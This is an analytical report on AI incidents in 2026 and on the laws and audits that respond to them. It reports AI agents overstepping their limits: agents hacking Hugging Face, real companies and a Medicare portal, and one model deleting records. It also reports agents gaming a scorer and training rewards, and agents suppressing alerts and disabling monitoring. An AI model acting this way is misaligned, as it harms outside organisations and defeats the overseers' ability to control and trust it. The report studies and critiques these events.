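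OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, while some others declined because they recognised it as unethical.

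The test helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. The attack did not improve their scores.

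METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed without a note saying so. The investigators spent six days on site. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

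The narrow scope matters more because it excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore check how the models behaved, but the account of which staff saw which warnings comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic had also meant its hacking tests to run offline, and told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

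Of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, while reasoning that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It later withdrew that claim. In a longer assessment, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open internet connection, and admits that it relied too much on Claude's stated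 beliefs.

The same assessment made the other two models look worse. In Anthropic's re-runs, the research model usually continued its attack, so its original restraint may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which was not in the company's first account. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a case that is harder to blame on a faulty setup, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions online.

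In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent also had permission to go online. It was researching medical spending for an internal test in June 2026 when Medicare's statistics portal refused it certain information. The agent then hacked in and read non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Cutting the test machines off from the internet would have prevented the attack but made the research impossible, so safety depended on the agent accepting a refusal from a website it was allowed to visit.

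### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
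- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and began repairs.
- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely concedes this, and says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the message board. Other staff had seen the board in May and identified it in June, but their knowledge did not reach the people who decided to resume testing.

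OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which use AI to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, might have helped. The company ran them on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

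OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the most severe alerts occurs, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule is much clearer than the one that left the June decision to on-call staff, but outsiders cannot see the alerts or time the responses.

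The shutdown took longer than 30 minutes. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. Six days later, staff found another version still in light use and shut it down too.

Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it monitored tests run by outside firms least closely. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have detected the incidents.

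In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic staff noticed that the company's first search had left out a set of transcripts. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which predated the other three and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Better monitors may still miss some cases. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated too. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour.

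### How long disclosure took

The delay between an incident and its disclosure is the time the company takes to notice the incident plus the time it then takes to tell anyone.

| Case | When it happened | When the company recognised it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | Full public account on 2 May |
| Grok, first case | 14 May 2025 | By 15 May | Public account on 15 May |
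| Grok, second case | 7–8 July 2025 | By 8 July | Full public account on 12 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July |

Millions of people could see the faults in GPT-4o and Grok, so the companies could only explain them. In the hacking cases, companies had more choice about how to respond.

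OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, the day after making the connection (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, and its investigators had found traces leading to OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement secret for long.

OpenAI was much slower to report the Medicare incident, which nobody else had noticed. Documents that the Australian government released in November, cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, then took 29 days to email a public inbox for security tips. OpenAI published its Hugging Face report halfway through that period.

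The notice came about twelve weeks after the break-in. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives a delay of nearly eight weeks because it dates the access to 18 July. The released documents date it to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. This explanation has some merit, since the review covered billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted officials' time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning and followed up with details. Anthropic began telling the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

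The Australian government also caused delays. Its staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard only after nine days. Australia has since closed the portal, moved the data and set up a taskforce whose work includes considering whether anyone broke the law. OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation.

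Anthropic's prompt notices are evidence against the idea that companies disclose only when someone else is about to expose them. But Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement made one hard to avoid. Without Hugging Face's public statement, the disclosures that followed might have come much later or not at all.

### When companies did stop

Several times in 2026, a company gave up time or a product for safety, although no regulator had ordered it to.

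After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August.

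OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a summary in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Publicity probably explains much of the timing of the August pauses. Both came after the companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and resuming at once would have been hard to defend. OpenAI gave the attack as a reason for its new safeguards but separately cited the abilities of its upcoming Astra models, which it thought might reach its critical threshold for hacking. Its safety framework may have contributed to the pause, but the public record does not show that OpenAI would have paused without the attack.

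Two earlier decisions at Anthropic are better evidence that an internal rule can work without outside pressure. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards and discarded three days of training. In April, the company discovered that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic then froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them.

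Nobody outside Anthropic was pressing it about these faults at the time, but fixing them also served its commercial interests, because a model that games its rewards may be worse at real work. Losing three days of training is a small loss compared with giving up a release. The public knows of both decisions only from Anthropic's post in August, when the company had good reason to show that it had been careful all along.

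GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain away, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after its own tests. The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let bad behaviour block a launch. But it also came in late September, after the Hugging Face attack and just after Australia's prime minister had complained publicly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By then, a release that led to another break-in would have done OpenAI serious harm.

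Legal risk is harder to separate from the other factors. Australia was considering a criminal referral in late September, but California did not sue OpenAI until November, after all of these decisions had been made. Company lawyers may well have expected such a case months earlier. A dated internal record would settle the question if it named the rule staff applied and showed that they applied it before the threat of exposure or a lawsuit arose, but none of these companies has published one.

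### What case reports can and cannot establish

METR has read the messages from an incident in which hundreds of agents cooperated to attack another company without human direction. This one well-documented incident proves that such an attack can happen, which a sceptic could have dismissed as speculation before July 2026.

Other companies can also learn what to fix from a detailed report. Anthropic was not part of the Hugging Face incident, but it now asks the outside firms that test its models to confirm beforehand that every task has a solution, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look elsewhere for answers. It also wants prompts to forbid the model from going online, not just tell it that it has no internet access.

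Case reports are much less useful for showing how often such incidents happen, because the rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After a wider search, the figure was seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. None of these figures measures how often Claude would attack a stranger's computer in ordinary use.

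The number of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's count rose from three to four within weeks. OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour the week before the Medicare news, while California alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI and the state may be counting different things, and the state has yet to prove its claim. A company that keeps few transcripts, or never searches them, would have nothing to report even if incidents had occurred.

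A ranking that takes off marks for every known incident penalizes companies that look for incidents, and it makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. The critical letter from Casar's office relied on facts that Anthropic had supplied, and a company that had disclosed nothing would not have received it. A fairer ranking would be based on how many records a company searched, whether an outsider checked the search, and how soon the company told the people affected.

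Investigators feel this pressure too. METR's staff wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting them in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of entry.

METR has since called for independent investigations that go further than its own. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether a model tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

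## What binding law requires, and how it has been enforced

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. Several statutes now let governments demand a developer's records without the developer's consent. So far, authorities have mostly used their powers to ask questions and file lawsuits, and courts have decided very little.

### Turning a framework into a duty

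California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal deployment.

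SB 53 gives a company's framework legal force by requiring the company to comply with it. If a framework promises that outside experts will test every model for bioweapons risk before release, and the company releases one without that testing, it violates the law and California's attorney general can sue. Before 2026, this would only have been a broken promise. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

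SB 53 lets each company decide the substance of its framework. It doesn't require a company to choose a strict threshold or to give testers 30 days instead of four. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days.

Other duties don't depend on what a company promised. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

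New York's RAISE Act follows the same design but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office to oversee the developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

| Law | Who is covered | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
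| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties reserved for those earning over $500 million | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. California would need to prove hundreds of separate violations of SB 53 to reach a similar sum.

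Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection against injury lawsuits. That would give companies a reason to seek certification and to prefer the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct.

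### Europe's rules and the Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. An open licence removes some documentation duties, except for systemic-risk models, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains.

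The Act's wording is general, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to help companies comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

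Under the safety chapter, a signatory's safety framework becomes evidence of legal compliance. Signatories must give the AI Office their framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, so the regulator can see details that the public cannot. The chapter also sets deadlines that the Act does not, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models without relying on the provider's account.

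The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, which are not findings that anyone broke the law. Some went to unnamed developers and covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks on compliance. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation.

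The training-data cases should be much easier to prove than the systemic-risk cases. The Commission only has to check whether the company published a summary of its training data and, if so, whether it was detailed enough. To show that a developer did too little about systemic risk, the Commission needs information from inside the company and has to decide what would have been enough.

It may also have to argue that the Act covers the recent hacking incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Act's text partly supports this view, because the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But OpenAI could reply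 that it never meant to test its agents in the real world. If a court agreed, the Act would not cover a laboratory accident involving a model that was not yet on the market, however much damage the accident did.

Developers have cooperated to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Commission officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies did so before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

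### Do legal duties weaken the promises?

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and the first public dispute over whether one had done so came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards to keep a model at that risk level from acting against its developer's wishes, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

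OpenAI denied any breach. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. When California sued over the Hugging Face attack nine months later, it had not charged OpenAI over the release.

Because of SB 53, the dispute was about a possible $1 million penalty and not only about whether OpenAI had kept its word, so the framework did become more than a promise. But the framework's ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence it would not have had if it had written "every model rated high for cybersecurity must have these safeguards before release". A lawyer advising another developer would probably notice that ambiguous wording protects the company that writes it.

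There is little direct evidence that developers have weakened their promises because of the law. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited its rivals' behaviour as the reason. OpenAI added its exception for reckless competitors in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed the bill. Companies were already loosening their frameworks when the promises carried little legal risk. SB 53 could have strengthened the incentive, but the timing doesn't show that it did. An internal email in which a lawyer advised cutting a promise because of SB 53 would be much better evidence, and an attorney general could subpoena it.

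One way to stop companies from lowering a standard is to write it into an agreement that they can't change alone. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites Politico for this. Bonta could insist on the agreement because OpenAI wanted his approval for the restructuring, and regulators can't count on having that leverage over every developer.

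### Investigations under older law

After the Hugging Face attack, American officials relied largely on consumer-protection law. A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on data privacy, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the attack began in an internal test. The difference matters legally because many product rules apply only once a company has put something on the market.

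The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed documents from OpenAI. The subpoena defines the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August 2026. Lawyers fix a date in this way when they expect a page to change, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The same precaution suits safety frameworks, since a company may revise its framework between the alleged breach and the lawsuit.

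Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June, before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices among the legal grounds, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state later asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would impose outside supervision that no American statute yet requires.

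A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, such as a broken public promise, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. An FTC order could therefore make a vague safety promise enforceable by restating it precisely. The investigation could also end without charges.

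### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

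The complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds a newer allegation from Bonta, who noted that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

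Coverage of the case often runs together what OpenAI admits, what the state alleges and what a court has found.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says OpenAI told it so |
| OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases | The state's allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices | The state's allegation |
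| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's allegation; OpenAI says it has cooperated |
| OpenAI broke California law | No court has ruled |

The figure of 27 comes from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the 80 cases are losses of control that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that used a forbidden website to pass a note might count as a loss of control. If OpenAI left more than 50 cases unpublished, that alone wouldn't be illegal, because companies have no general duty to publish every failed test. The omission would matter if OpenAI had suggested that its public list was complete.

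The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) takes the quotation from CyberScoop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

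OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That may be a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its testing.

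California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would total only $400,000 if each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, but courts can count misleading statements separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh devices, largely by counting each misleading document as a violation. A court order could still matter more than the money, because it could set rules for how OpenAI tests its models.

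### Why a frontier law may not fit a frontier accident

Neither claim is brought under SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But after the best-documented loss of control so far, California led with general laws that are not specific to AI.

The definitions in SB 53 may be part of the reason. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could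 argue that the attack met none of these conditions, and the state would have to prove otherwise before it could punish a late report.

The deception claim doesn't require a catastrophe like that. California has to show that OpenAI made a statement likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone relied on it. "Constant oversight" is a fairly specific factual claim, and OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests in question. If it did promise constant oversight of those tests, that admission would help the state's case. OpenAI could reply that engineers were watching in other ways, so the case may depend on exactly what it wrote and when.

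The nuisance claim requires a broader judgment about whether the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. California argues that it does, but hacking tests also help developers learn which safeguards a model needs. Public nuisance claims have succeeded against hazardous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint in homes when they knew it was dangerous. But lead paint remains in a home after it is applied, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. California will probably have to show that OpenAI's current testing endangers the public, and OpenAI has changed its safeguards since July.

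A ruling for California on the deception claim would show that a court can enforce a specific public promise about AI safety. It would show little about whether the safeguards were adequate, since a company can accurately describe weak ones. A loss could mean that OpenAI behaved properly, or only that its promises were too vague to prove false. A settlement would probably leave both questions open, unless OpenAI admitted the facts or agreed to precise future duties.

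### Employees who report problems

Much of the evidence for cases like this is inside the company, so authorities depend on employees who are willing to talk. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a sales engineer who sees a false claim about testing. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

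California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so it would cover the sales engineer for reporting a suspected violation of SB 53. Someone who reports a danger that involves no breach of the law has less protection. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

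California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. No court has tested this claim either. In its subpoena, Alabama demands the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, which would let investigators interview them. But it would also give the government the names of staff who spoke in confidence, and that might deter others from speaking up. Alabama could reduce that risk by asking for the concerns first and for names only where it needs a witness.

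### Who should make the rules

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, such as the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order can't do so by itself. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

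Congress has not passed its own law on frontier AI, although frontier developers say they want national rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. But a company might want national rules either because they would be stricter or because they would replace stricter state laws. OpenAI's position on SB 53 is disputed for this reason. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to remove the bill's requirements for companies that work with the federal government on evaluations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

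State officials argue that they can't wait for Congress. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed federal pre-emption, the overriding of state law, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan group of colleagues asked Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). These positions are compatible if the federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed.

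States have conflicts of interest too. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. This dependence could easily make the state reluctant to enforce the law against the two companies, though Bonta's suit suggests that it doesn't always.

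Critics of state laws say that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most, since a large company can afford lawyers in every state. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer could meet the shorter deadline everywhere, but its lawyers would still have to work out what counts as an incident under each law.

This objection is weaker for frontier laws than for state rules on chatbots, hiring software or training data, which can apply to a company with ten employees. Few small companies can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues. A federal law could remove most of the duplication by adopting one definition and one reporting form, while still letting state attorneys general sue.

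Companies can also challenge state laws in court. xAI has sued to block a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI claims the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries instead of suing. Companies could raise arguments similar to xAI's against a duty to publish a safety framework.

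The effect of any federal ban on state enforcement would depend on its wording. The House version of the 2025 ban would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, but it exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else. Under such a ban, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53 but still able to pursue the two claims it brought against OpenAI.

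## What outside inspectors are allowed to see

California filed its suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face. An inspector working inside a developer could catch a false safety claim much sooner, perhaps before a release. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that small outside teams would work in their offices, but the two companies set quite different terms.

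### What a public interface hides

Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. They send a model questions through its public interface and read the answers. Testers can prove this way that a model will write a convincing phishing email, but failing to get one doesn't prove that it never will, because a cleverer prompt might work. The model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than any they find.

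The tester also can't be sure which system answered. Some providers switch to a weaker or compressed version of a model when demand is high, or update the model partway through an evaluation, without telling the tester. If a tester sends 5,000 questions about pathogens and the provider changes the model after the first 2,000, the final score doesn't accurately measure either version.

Even a perfect test of one product can give the wrong idea of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a mistaken conclusion about the whole drawn from one part. The developer of a hospital's chatbot might pass every test while its own engineers use an internal version with fewer filters and wider permissions. It might relax a filter a week after the test. Its model might refuse a harmful request made in one conversation but complete it when a user splits it into innocent-looking steps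 across several conversations. Or the company might defend its public service well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without filters.

Ordinary accounts do have one advantage for testing how well a company catches abusive customers, because the company may give special treatment to an account it knows belongs to an auditor. Testers who pose as customers may have to break the terms of service, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith research.

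### Four levels of assurance

The audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposal leaves out wider social changes, such as people losing skills by relying on AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers harms like emotional dependence. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would have no reason to ask whether a chatbot was making lonely users dependent on it.

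Auditors would also examine the company itself. Records of how it used its chips could reveal a training run it never mentioned, and interviews could show that staff routinely skip a documented safety step.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels because a three-week audit and a three-year one justify different amounts of confidence. At each higher level, the auditor verifies more directly and takes less on trust.

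| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
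| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including weights and training data | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, samples of the chips themselves and unannounced visits | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography holds | Several million dollars a year |

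Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are rough guesses, but the costs would not be a heavy burden on the companies. For a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Suppose a developer claims that outside testers had thirty days with a new model, when they had only four. An auditor at level 1 would check the claim against whatever documents the company supplied and probably accept it. At level 2, the auditor could look at the release records and interview staff who dealt with the testers. That should expose a careless exaggeration, unless the auditor sampled a different release. At level 3, the auditor would have followed the release as it happened, and level 4 is meant for a developer willing to forge the access logs.

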